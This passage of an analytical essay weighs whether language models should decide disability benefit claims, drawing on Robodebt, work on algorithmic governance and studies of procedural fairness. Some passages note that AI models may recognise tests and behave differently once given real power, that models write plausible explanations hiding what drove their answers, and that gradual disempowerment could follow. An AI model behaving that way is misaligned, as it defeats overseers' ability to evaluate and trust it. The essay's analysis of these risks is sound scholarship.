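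Language models may be less consistent than GPT-5's perfect score suggests. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that they are not yet fit for judges to use in interpreting legal texts, because the results their supporters rely on are brittle and often arbitrary. Posner and Saran got the same answers from GPT-5 when they reworded its instructions, but they did this for only one case. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes the choice of model as itself an exercise of legal judgement. An agency that replaced one model with another might change who gets the benefit without changing the regulation.

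Some critics think that a machine could not make a real exception, however well it performed. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the kind of reasons that a valid judgment needs. This could affect its decisions, because equity is for cases that nobody foresaw, where past patterns may be a poor guide. But an agency can test that by inventing strange cases and seeing how the model handles them.

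If the model passes, the remaining objection concerns what the claimant is owed. Aristotle's argument doesn't settle that, because it requires the decision the drafters would have made but doesn't specify who should make it. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) do give a moral ground for wanting a person. They hold that using language models to decide what a law means is politically illegitimate because it cuts short human discretion. But that claim is about who has the authority to interpret the law, and it would apply equally to an ordinary case where the wording worked perfectly.

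A more practical worry is that agencies won't want machines that make exceptions. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* predicts that AI in the courts will encourage a turn towards "codified justice", and that this will matter most where people now value discretionary moral judgement. A minister who can buy cheap, uniform decisions may well stop asking for anything else. That would be a good reason to write the power to make exceptions into law before buying the machine. Apart from this worry, the need for equity is an objection to rigid rules, whether a clerk or a machine applies them.

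### Mercy

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than justice allows, out of concern for them. If Aristotle is right, justice entitles the disability claimant to the money, so paying her is not an act of mercy. She might resent an official who acted as if he were doing her a favour.

Suppose that two years later the agency finds it has overpaid her by £600, because she forgot to report that she had moved in with her sister. The regulation covers this situation exactly, and she owes the money. But her sister has just died, and an official writes off the debt.

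The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raised a problem for this kind of decision in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. If the bereavement is a good reason to let her off, it seems that justice should already take it into account, and the official is only being just. If it isn't, he is failing to do his job. Murphy finds mercy easier to understand when people give up something of their own, as a lender does by forgiving a loan. But the official is giving up public money, and other people who lost a sister may have had to repay what they owed. A legislature can partly answer this by authorising officials to write off debts, since the official then acts for the state, which is the lender.

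Some people value mercy because nobody is entitled to it. A lender who could insist on repayment and chooses not to has shown concern for the borrower, who has a reason to be grateful. If the agency programs a language model to cancel debts below £1,000 after a death in the family, the claimant has an entitlement instead, and can appeal if the model fails to apply it. The same would be true if the agency gave that instruction to its officials, so the instruction removes the mercy, whoever or whatever carries it out. A model with an open-ended power to forgive is a harder case. If it cannot care about the claimant, it is doubtful that it would be showing her mercy, even if it cancelled the same debts as a kind official. Some would go further and say that only someone who might one day need mercy can give it, much as some say that only someone who could be put on trial may judge.

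Many claimants would rather have the entitlement than depend on an official's mercy, because they would then have to make a good impression on him, and those who are articulate or remind him of his own family will probably do better. If the model forgives exactly the debts that officials would have forgiven, the claimant still keeps her £600 and loses only the knowledge that somebody chose to let her keep it. She may care about that a good deal, but someone wrongly refused a disability benefit loses far more.

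Mercy also does not require people to make the original decisions. A legislature could assign those to people or algorithms, whichever made fewer mistakes, and let an official later reduce a debt or penalty but never increase it. Presidents and monarchs use pardons in much this way. A harsh official could then not make the original decision worse, though a prejudiced one could still show mercy only to people he liked.

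## Errors at scale, capture and irreversibility

Suppose the language model gets more individual claims right than officials do, even when exceptional cases are included. Giving it every claim in the country could still be unwise, because that would change how mistakes spread, who can misuse the benefits system, and how easily anyone could go back to the old one. These worries are prudential, and they still hold under the equal-performance test only if the agency measures results claim by claim. A measure that included the risk of a nationwide failure would cover them too.

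### A hundred offices or one system

If 100 benefit offices each interpret the disability regulation for themselves, and each has an independent 10% chance of adopting an unlawful reading, ten offices will be wrong on average. If a single computer system serves all 100 and has a 5% chance of adopting an unlawful reading, the average is only five.

With separate offices, the chance that more than 20 are wrong is below one in a thousand, and the chance that all of them are wrong is practically zero. The single system has a 5% chance of being wrong everywhere and a 95% chance of being right everywhere, whereas with separate offices somebody will almost certainly suffer from an unlawful reading.

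Anyone who cares only about the average number of errors should choose the single system. To prefer the separate offices, you have to think that errors in all 100 offices at once are more than twice as bad as the same number of scattered ones. They might be, because the appeals would all arrive together and overwhelm the tribunals, and the error would be harder to notice. Two sisters with the same condition who get different answers in different towns will ask why, but if every office makes the same mistake, it looks like the law. If a shared error lasted four years and a scattered one lasted one, the single system would produce an average of 20 office-years of unlawful decisions, against ten for the separate offices. However, one correction would fix the single system everywhere.

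The calculation's assumption that human offices err independently favours people, because real offices share manuals, training and lawyers. Anderson (2023), who was Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman and investigated complaints about government, gives an example in *Lessons in lawfulness*. From at least 2003 until December 2020, when an unrelated change in the law ended the practice, the national benefits agency unlawfully spread some claimants' earnings over two or more fortnights. This affected about 100,000 actual and potential debts. The courts took even longer to settle how the agency should have counted such earnings. Dino (2026), in *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*, reports a ruling about a man whose payslips from 2014 and 2015 did not show which days he had worked. Whatever part software played, the mistake came from a reading of the law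 that the whole agency shared.

### Robodebt

The same agency ran the scheme known as Robodebt. Before it began, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which a claimant's declared earnings differed from what employers had told the tax office. They read each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, according to the overview of the public inquiry (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023; reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), software compared the two figures and the claimant had to explain any difference online. If she did not reply, or only confirmed the total, the software divided her earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then raised a debt against her for any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit she had received.

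The law required the agency to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight. A woman might earn $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other 16. Her income for the year would be $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having earned $500 in each of the 16 fortnights when she earned nothing.

From September 2016 the robodebt scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share another $475 million under a further settlement.

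Robodebt's software did exactly what people had designed it to do, although the scheme looks like an example of shared machine error. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, but the version that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. A pilot that year implied that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts from the commission's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

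The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one official intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four other people of corruption.

Clerks working by hand would have done the same kind of harm, but more slowly. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff raised debts from the same tax data when people did not respond. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the government's planned 866,857 reviews would have taken 43 years. People supplied the unlawful rule, and automation let them apply it to a large part of the country before anyone could stop them. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt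 report highlights automation risk*).

A more capable machine, such as a language model that read the whole file, could have noticed that the woman had already sent in her payslips. But a whistleblower said that the department did not let its officers check the software's results against evidence people had already provided, and managers would presumably have restricted a language model in the same way.

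### Staff who can refuse

Whether the language model would have followed such an instruction is the subject of a different worry. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in December 2025, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that government by algorithm could be dangerous even if the algorithms were as good as anyone can imagine. His argument runs roughly like this:

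1. People in power sometimes give hasty, unlawful or tyrannical orders.
2. Officials who can argue, delay or refuse prevent some of these orders from taking effect.
3. An algorithm carries out whatever orders it receives.
4. So replacing officials with algorithms removes a protection against abuse of power, however accurate the algorithms are.

In the disability case, suppose a minister wants to cut awards by a fifth without changing the law. If 500 officials decide the claims, some will object, some will go on paying people who qualify, and somebody will probably talk to a journalist. With a scoring model, one person can make the cut in an afternoon by raising the threshold for an award from 0.5 to 0.7.

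Much of the protection comes from the number of people involved. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 200 officials, and each has only a 2% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The arithmetic is the same as for the hundred offices, but here the officials' independence protects the public from their superiors.

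Livermore doesn't think a human in the loop would be enough. Isolated workers who click "approve" all day have no forum for argument and little chance of persuading anyone. He reserves the word "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support genuinely human institutions, and calls a system without places where people can resist an "algoarchy".

Robodebt poses a problem for premise 2. Staff did warn their managers, and one spoke to a journalist in January 2017, but within 15 minutes the minister dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the advice. The scheme ended only after two people took the government to court. So officials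 can know that an order is wrong and say so, yet make very little difference for years. Still, the lawyers' warnings and the whistleblower's account gave later investigators much of their evidence, and an agency without staff to record such concerns would be harder to investigate.

Officials can also obstruct good orders. One who dislikes disabled claimants can quietly resist a minister who wants to treat them more generously. Livermore gives the example of Albania, whose government announced that, to stop corruption, an artificial intelligence avatar would award all its supplier contracts, worth over a billion dollars a year. He accepts that this may be defensible, but worries that it could also stop officials from using contracts to build alliances that might challenge the people in power. Whether that would be a loss depends largely on which alliances it prevented.

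Premise 3 seems weakest for language models, because their developers already train them to refuse some requests. An agency's model could refuse to apply a threshold that breached the law, and perhaps notify a court. It might do so more reliably than an official who depends on the salary. But the refusal would be a single safeguard. Anyone who can retrain the model can remove it, and if one copy of the model complies, the rest probably will too. The safeguard could replace 200 officials only if someone other than the minister controlled it.

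This worry is about what a government would do with such power. Some philosophers also think that subjecting people to power they cannot check is wrong in itself, even if nobody abuses it.

### Governments that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens in large part because they depend on them. Citizens influence the state explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because it needs them to pay taxes, do its work and fight its wars. States built schools when they needed educated workers and extended political rights when they needed willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd.

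If AI did most of the work, the state could raise its revenue by taxing AI profits. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and might also predict and stop protests. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the voters would have less to lose. This could happen without any AI seizing power, if each ministry simply adopted whatever worked better, under pressure from rival countries and its own budget, until people had little influence left. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

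Their main precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Such states often find it easier to ignore their people. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Governments also support many people whose work they don't need. A disability claimant pays little tax and will never fight a war, but she gets her benefit because voters want the state to help people like her, or might need it themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still needs those voters, which gives them leverage, and that we have never seen what happens when it needs almost nobody. That is true, but it also means there is little evidence about how fast elections and courts would weaken.

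The argument also depends on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give people time to notice what they were losing. But if the argument is right, an agency could make an excellent case for automating each of its decisions in turn, and citizens would still regret the combined effect.

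### When it pays to wait

A country that handed government over to a machine and regretted it might be unable to reverse the decision, which is a separate reason for caution. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is better than the present arrangement. Handing over gains *G* if the machine is better and causes a permanent loss *L* if it is worse. The country could also wait until it finds out, losing *c* by the delay, and then hand over only if the machine is better.

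- Handing over now is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average.
- Waiting is worth *pG* − *c*.

Waiting is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. Suppose the machine is 90% likely to be better, the gain would be £100 million, the loss £500 million and the cost of waiting £20 million. Handing over now is worth £90 million − £50 million = £40 million, and waiting is worth £90 million − £20 million = £70 million. With this loss and this cost of waiting, the country should wait as long as there is more than a 4% chance that the machine is worse. So it can make sense to keep a human system that is probably inferior.

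*G* drops out of the condition because the country gets the gain under either policy if the machine is better. In practice, waiting loses some of the gain, and *c* should include that loss. If the machine would be useful for 20 years and it takes two to find out whether it is better, waiting loses about a tenth of *G* whenever it is. Much of this loss falls on the people whom officials wrongly refuse in those two years, and for some of them the harm will be permanent too.

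The calculation also treats the handover as all or nothing and the machine's quality as fixed, although an update could make a good system bad. It compares averages, so it leaves out any special aversion to disaster. Finally, it assumes that people will act on what they learn. The Robodebt pilot produced alarming results, but the government went ahead without properly evaluating them, so in that case the time spent on testing achieved nothing.

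The most doubtful assumption is that waiting reveals whether the machine is good. Recent AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, so test results are weaker evidence of how they would behave with real power. Suppose a test never rejects a good machine but catches a bad one only with probability *q*. Waiting for the test is then better than handing over now only when (1 − *p*)*qL* is greater than *c*. If *q* is 0.3, the left side falls from £50 million to £15 million, less than the £20 million cost of waiting.

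Poor tests do not make it wise to hand over, though. They leave the country to choose between handing over without good evidence and keeping people in charge indefinitely. Keeping people is better when the expected loss from handing over, (1 − *p*)*L*, is greater than the expected gain, *pG*. If the possible loss is £500 million, the country should take the risk, because the expected loss is £50 million and the expected gain is £90 million. It should keep people in charge if the possible loss is £1 billion, since the expected loss is then £100 million and the expected gain is still £90 million.

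A benefits office may be able to recover much of *L* by cancelling the contract and paying people back. But refunds can't make up for some of the harm. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after they were accused under Robodebt of owing money. The agency can also lose the ability to go back to using human officials. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries. An agency that stopped training officials twenty years earlier may have nobody to bring in.

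For a whole state, *L* could be so large that, under the formula, waiting is better at almost any level of doubt. That should make us a little suspicious of the formula. Waiting might also carry a small chance of permanent disaster, for instance if slower human governments mishandled a pandemic, and to be fair we should add that risk to *c*.

### Diverse systems and staged handover

An advocate of automation can accept all this and propose replacing the single system with five from different developers, each serving 20 offices. If each system has an independent 5% chance of adopting an unlawful reading, the average number of wrong offices is still five, but the chance that all 100 are wrong falls from one in 20 to about one in three million. Disagreements between the systems would also reveal errors, as the two sisters did.

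Using several different systems protects against error only to the extent that they fail independently, and systems that learned from similar data may misread a regulation in the same way. Diversity would not have prevented Robodebt, because five different programs instructed to average people's income would all have averaged it. It also does little to prevent capture if the same minister commissions all five, although it might help if the courts or the Ombudsman controlled one and could use it to check the rest.

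A staged handover deals better with irreversibility. The agency could let the model decide a random tenth of claims, compare its decisions with those of officials, and expand only if the results were good. Advocates of a full handover require a similar record of lower-stakes decisions. Starting with a tenth of claims limits a shared error to a tenth of claimants and keeps the staff needed to reverse the handover. But Robodebt was also introduced in stages, going from pilots to a limited release to about 1,000 people, and then to 20,000 a week, with known problems unresolved. Stages help only if someone has the power to stop the next one and is willing to use it. A model that behaves well with a tenth of the claims might also behave differently with all of them, particularly if it can distinguish the two situations.

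A more combative reply is that human states already have all these faults. The Australian agency misread the law for 17 years. Officials helped to hide Robodebt's illegality, and the bodies that should have stopped it didn't. Throughout history, governments staffed entirely by people have carried out atrocities because enough of those people obeyed. The reply shows that it's unfair to compare a captured machine with an incorruptible civil service. But it doesn't show that the risks are equal, because obedient machines would remove some of the limits on a tyrant's power. A tyrant who relies on people has to keep paying, persuading or frightening them, and eventually grows old.

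The Royal Commission's recommendations combine human judgement with automation. It wanted agencies to consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback, and to let independent experts examine their algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. None of this requires an official to decide each claim. But the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, warned that preventing another such scheme would depend on the will of the government of the day, which offers little protection if the government itself is at fault.

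Shared error will probably stop being a reason to keep people before the other grounds do. Diverse systems and good audits could make it rarer than it is among human offices, perhaps quite soon in an ordinary benefits agency. The case for waiting weakens as good evidence accumulates, and it was never strong where mistakes are easy to undo. The danger of capture could last much longer. Making the machine more accurate doesn't reduce that danger and may well increase it, because a more capable system is more useful to whoever controls it. The danger would lapse only if a country found a safeguard against rulers turning the machines on the public, and the safeguard worked at least as well as making rulers rely on people.

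Even then, it is a reason to have enough people in government who can refuse, and they need not be the people who decide benefit claims. If the country kept human judges, auditors and soldiers, the disability claimant might have no prudential reason to object to a machine deciding her case.

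## Being heard, being given reasons and being judged by a fellow human

Even if a machine decided disability claims as well as officials do, and other safeguards against abuse stayed in place, a claimant might still say that the agency had wronged her. She could complain that nobody listened to her, that nobody gave her the real reasons, or that the machine could never need to make such a claim itself. These complaints don't depend on her having got the wrong result, so they rest on moral grounds.

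### Being heard

The argument from participation runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has her own view of her situation and of how the law applies to it.
2. To govern her with respect, the state must let her put that view to whoever decides her case, and the decider must take it seriously.
3. A machine cannot take anyone's view seriously.
4. So a state that lets a machine decide her case fails to treat her with respect.

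The first two premises follow the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes his description of law as governing people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them. Elsewhere he contrasts this with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Premise 3 is close to a worry that Chen and colleagues draw from another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller. He thought the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments sets adjudication apart, and presenting them would be pointless before something that cannot respond to reasons.

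An official with wide discretion meets the demand in premise 2 if he listens. The rule-bound official can't act on what the claimant tells her, and the scoring model can't take it as input. If taking the claimant's view seriously means that a good argument can change the decision, the language model meets the demand. Hearings before people can also make no difference, as was true of many held by the bail judges who had already made up their minds.

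Premise 3 therefore needs a stricter reading, on which only someone who understands and cares can really hear a person. Chen and colleagues tested whether the public agrees. In September 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one version of a story about John, who loses his case. In some versions he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, in others he wants bail, and in the rest he receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also differed in whether a human or an algorithm decides, whether John has a hearing, and whether the reasoning is as easy to follow as a flowchart or too complex to describe simply. If an algorithm holds the hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from one to seven. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

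| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first study | Effect, second study |
|---|---:|---:|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second study, people thought an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning was about as fair as a human who offered neither. They rated a human who offered both as fairer still.

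Participants evidently saw some point in addressing a computer. But in both studies a hearing seemed to add less when the decider was an algorithm than when it was a human (0.23 points instead of 0.36 in the larger study). Neither difference was statistically significant, but a rough pooling of the two comes close, so it would be unwise to conclude that people see no difference.

Chen and colleagues also estimated why people thought the algorithm less fair. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27%. Whether the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt he had a chance to put his case for only 2%. Most of the explained part of the gap is prudential, and might close if people came to trust the algorithm. Participants had read that both deciders were highly accurate, but they seem not to have fully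 believed it about the algorithm. The estimates rest on a strong assumption that the researchers say they cannot verify. They also leave nearly 30% of the gap unexplained, and some of that could reflect a wish for a human as such.

John's judges in this experiment were spectators with nothing at stake. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants had a financial stake in how money was redistributed. Over 60% preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but participants rated human decisions more favourably. They may value impartiality when choosing who decides and prefer a human once the decision is made, although concern about bias did not explain their choice.

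Such experiments cannot establish whether a machine hearing is respectful, because people can be content with treatment that slights them. A better defence of premise 3 appeals to standing. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) draws on work by Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that being treated well by someone in authority shows you that you count in your community. A language model isn't a member of the community, so its politeness doesn't show that any member respects the claimant. Still, somebody chose to give her an unlimited interview, and that choice can show respect, just as a town can show respect for wheelchair users by building a ramp. An agency that bought the scoring model to avoid the trouble of listening would show disrespect.

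### Being given reasons

After the city of Washington used a proprietary model to help decide which teachers to dismiss, a maths teacher called Sarah Bax asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes up her question in *The Right to Explanation*. The argument has four steps:

1. People who live under powerful institutions that they can't avoid have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes.
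2. They can't do this if they don't understand how the institutions make decisions.
3. Explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives do, at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to explanations.

One alternative is to give people evidence and let them work out what went wrong. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs and learned from a friend only that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts, partly because most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer in the family.

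The right to explanation requires decision-makers to tell people the relevant rule, the main reasons for it, and what generally leads to success. It doesn't usually require them to explain the motives behind a particular decision. Vredenburgh gives the example of Robodebt, where people who learned that the software averaged their yearly income could correct their debts without knowing anything more about how it had handled their files.

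The rule-bound official satisfies this right most easily. That official can tell the claimant that the rule requires four failed tasks and that she has none, and she can then campaign for a better rule. The official with discretion may do worse, because if he suspects malingering and doesn't say so, she can't respond to the suspicion. The agency could build a simpler model that gives similar answers to the scoring model and tell her that her age and diagnosis counted most, but that wouldn't explain why her age should affect what she is entitled to. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to meet the rules. The language model's four pages seem to give the claimant more than she could demand under this right.

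The right to explanation doesn't require a human decider. Vredenburgh says it applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and suggests that some of the free experts could be AI systems.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that people with power owe explanations primarily to the public on whose behalf, or with whose permission, they act. A claimant who gets her money may not care why, but the public needs to know whether the agency applied the right rules, used proper evidence and treated like cases alike. Lazar compares relying on guidance whose basis nobody understands to living by a horoscope. He also distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining it, which means showing how and why it came about, and who made it.

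On this account, the language model's four pages might justify the decision very well without explaining it. They show that the claimant ought to get the benefit, but something else may have caused the model to award it.

One objection to both arguments is that many lawful decisions come without reasons. An American jury can send someone to prison for decades without giving any, and many people who want human judgement consider juries the best example of it. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh could reply that a defendant at least knows the charge, hears the evidence and learns the law from the judge's instructions. This reply helps Lazar less, because nobody outside the jury room knows how the jurors reasoned.

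Another objection is that people don't reliably know their own reasons. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but almost all denied that its position had influenced them when the researchers asked. Officials may be no better at knowing their own reasons. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment wrote nothing about the defendant's character, though it seems to have influenced them more than the precedent did.

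Early language models made a similar mistake. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when the correct answer to every sample question was "A", models became more likely to answer "A" to the next question. They then wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a person or a model reached a decision.

The difference is that an agency can test the model. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's remark that nobody can reliably ask a human judge to decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed. An agency can easily run this kind of test on a language model. Suppose it runs the woman's claim 100 times with her rests in the file and 100 times without them. If the model awards the benefit 95 times with the rests and 90 times without, the rests made little difference,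 whatever reasons are given in the four pages. If the totals are 95 and three, the rests made nearly all the difference. The agency can also vary her surname or the way she speaks, which should not affect the decision. This method can miss the effect of unusual combinations of facts, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test, but an agency can still examine a model far more closely than it can examine its officials.

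A claimant who loses has the most need for the stated reasons to be the real ones. If the model rejects her claim because of her grammar but writes two pages about her ability to cook, she will challenge the wrong thing in her appeal. An agency could reduce the harm by treating stated reasons as binding in later cases, even if they did not produce the first decision. The next claimant who needs long rests could then rely on them.

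Some people would still be dissatisfied. An abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's listing of lectures, mentions the desire to be judged by an agent who can grasp and explain moral reasons. Afrouzi's argument that AI judges rely on patterns of syntax would imply that they cannot do this, however well their explanations predict their decisions. This desire survives the equal-performance test, but an explanation alone cannot satisfy it, because someone must also hold the reasons as their own. An official might meet it by reading the four pages and signing them if she agrees. Her signature means something only if she is also free to refuse it, which gives her a share in the decision.

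### Being judged by someone who could be judged

Both officials might fall ill one day and have to claim the benefit themselves, which neither machine ever will. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think that this sort of difference matters. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a democracy, judging other people should be a form of self-rule.
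2. It is self-rule only if the person who judges is also vulnerable to judgement, so that the roles could be reversed.
3. A machine is not vulnerable in this way.
4. So certain kinds of judgement should remain with people, even if machines become better by every measure of results.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the same public as the defendant and return to it afterwards, so they can see that they might have been in the defendant's place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system would be ready for robot jurors only if it also had robot defendants.

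Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later added, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that reversible roles make mercy easier and that automating mercy is impossible even in principle. A summary of a Brennan-Marquez lecture in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the more cautious prediction that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice.

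Taken literally, Premise 2 excludes many human judges. In England only a woman can commit the crime of infanticide, but men sit on the juries that try it. Judges who hear asylum claims are usually citizens of the country where asylum is sought, so it cannot deport them as it could the claimants. Hong Kong's highest court has long included judges from Britain and Australia, who return home after hearing cases. Adults judge children in youth courts, although they will never be children again themselves. Few people think this makes all these judgements illegitimate.

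A defender could loosen the premise. The asylum judge could have been born in the claimant's country, and the male juror can at least imagine being a desperate parent. They share a human vulnerability with the person they judge, and a machine doesn't. This excludes machines and keeps the human judges, but it gives up much of the connection with self-rule, because a foreign judge who feels for the defendant is still not a fellow citizen applying a shared law. The strict version of the argument therefore excludes too many people, and the loose version needs a new explanation of why shared vulnerability should matter when it doesn't improve the decision.

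Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, suggests that role-reversibility may not matter in itself, because it is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, one reason to want human judges to live under their own rulings is to discourage them from being cruel or selfish, and a machine with no interests of its own might not need the discouragement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably reply that they are describing a duty rather than a way to improve judges, but then they need to say who is wronged when the roles can't be reversed and the decision is just as good.

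The disability case shows how little reversibility can do. The rule-bound official might develop the claimant's condition next year, but she still has to refuse the claim. The official who suspects malingering might develop it too, but he may never think about that. The minister who commissioned the language model and the voters who elected her can all fall ill and have to deal with the model themselves. In that sense, the community is still applying to itself a system it chose.

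The argument seems stronger where a decision condemns someone. A guilty verdict blames the defendant as well as predicting or classifying, and it is at least plausible that blame should come from people who must obey the same law. Finding that someone needs help with washing doesn't blame her, but if she is accused of faking her condition, she might reasonably want a person to make the accusation to her face.

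### Being treated as an individual

The scoring model's refusal is based on what happened to other people with similar entries, so the claimant may also object that she has a right to have the agency consider *her*.

The usual reply is that people generalise too. An official who believes her because she gives precise, unrehearsed details, or doubts her because she walked in briskly, is relying on his experience of other claimants. Frederick Schauer made this case in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). If every judgement about a person uses generalisations, nobody can have a right to a decision without them.

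That reply is correct but doesn't fully answer her. Suppose that 100 claimants have the same entries as she does and that eight of them are entitled to the benefit. The scoring model refuses all 100 and is right about 92. An official who interviews them pays four of the eight and four people who aren't entitled, so he is also right about 92. Suppose too that the differences even out among other claimants, so that the model and the official make the same number of each kind of mistake overall. The eight could still complain that nothing they said would have made a difference to the model, whereas each had an even chance with the official.

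This complaint survives the equal-performance test, provided that the agreed measures count only totals. But it applies equally to the rule-bound official, who would also refuse all eight. It does not apply to the language model, which lets each claimant supply the facts that distinguish her from the rest. So a claimant can reasonably demand a decider that will consider further evidence about her, but the decider need not be a person.

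Judging people by statistics seems more insulting when the judgement is about how they will behave. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals includes giving proper weight to the choices they have made in their own lives. A model that flags a woman for suspected fraud because people of her age in her district have cheated does not give her own choices proper weight, and neither does an official who is prejudiced against the district.

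### A human decision or a human encounter

An agency could let a machine make the decision and still satisfy much of the demand for respect by having an official meet the claimant, listen to her and explain the result. *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* argues that patients justifiably expect mutual recognition from a clinical encounter and that chatbots can't provide it because they only mimic it. But a doctor can recognise a patient as a person even if software made the diagnosis.

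When Indiana tried to automate welfare eligibility, a case Vredenburgh discusses, claimants received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Under the old system they could have called a caseworker, who might have told them that they had left out a signature. The caseworker was valuable here because she could explain the notice and sometimes take the claimant's side, and she didn't need to decide the claim to do either.

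But meeting someone powerless can be worse than meeting no one. The rule-bound official may listen kindly for an hour and then refuse. A 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, which Wielinga and Buijsman describe, suggests that some influence over the result is important. People didn't think an algorithm's division of goods among a group was any fairer after the researchers explained how the algorithm made it, but they did when the group could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. They may have valued having a say, or they may have found that they couldn't improve on the algorithm's answer.

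The official who meets the claimant should therefore be able to add facts to her file and demand a fresh decision. The claimant then has someone who can act on what she says, while the machine still weighs the evidence. Only two of the claims require more. Giving her reasons that somebody holds requires a person who can reject the machine's answer, and role-reversibility requires a person to do the judging. The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects moral grounds of this kind for a right to a human decision. If the machine becomes more accurate than the official, acting on them will also lead to more wrongful refusals. A meeting with an official avoids most of that harm, since someone who listens well but weighs evidence poorly can hear the claimant without causing her to lose her benefit.

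## Legitimacy: whether deciding better gives a right to rule

Even if the disability claimant has met an official, said everything she wanted to say and learned the true reasons for the decision, she can ask what gives the agency's machine the right to decide whether she has an income. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) separate the questions of who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness concern only how someone uses power. If a defendant asks why Magistrate Smith may set his bail and Joe may not, saying that Smith is accurate and fair doesn't answer the question, because Joe might be too.

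### Knowing better and being in charge

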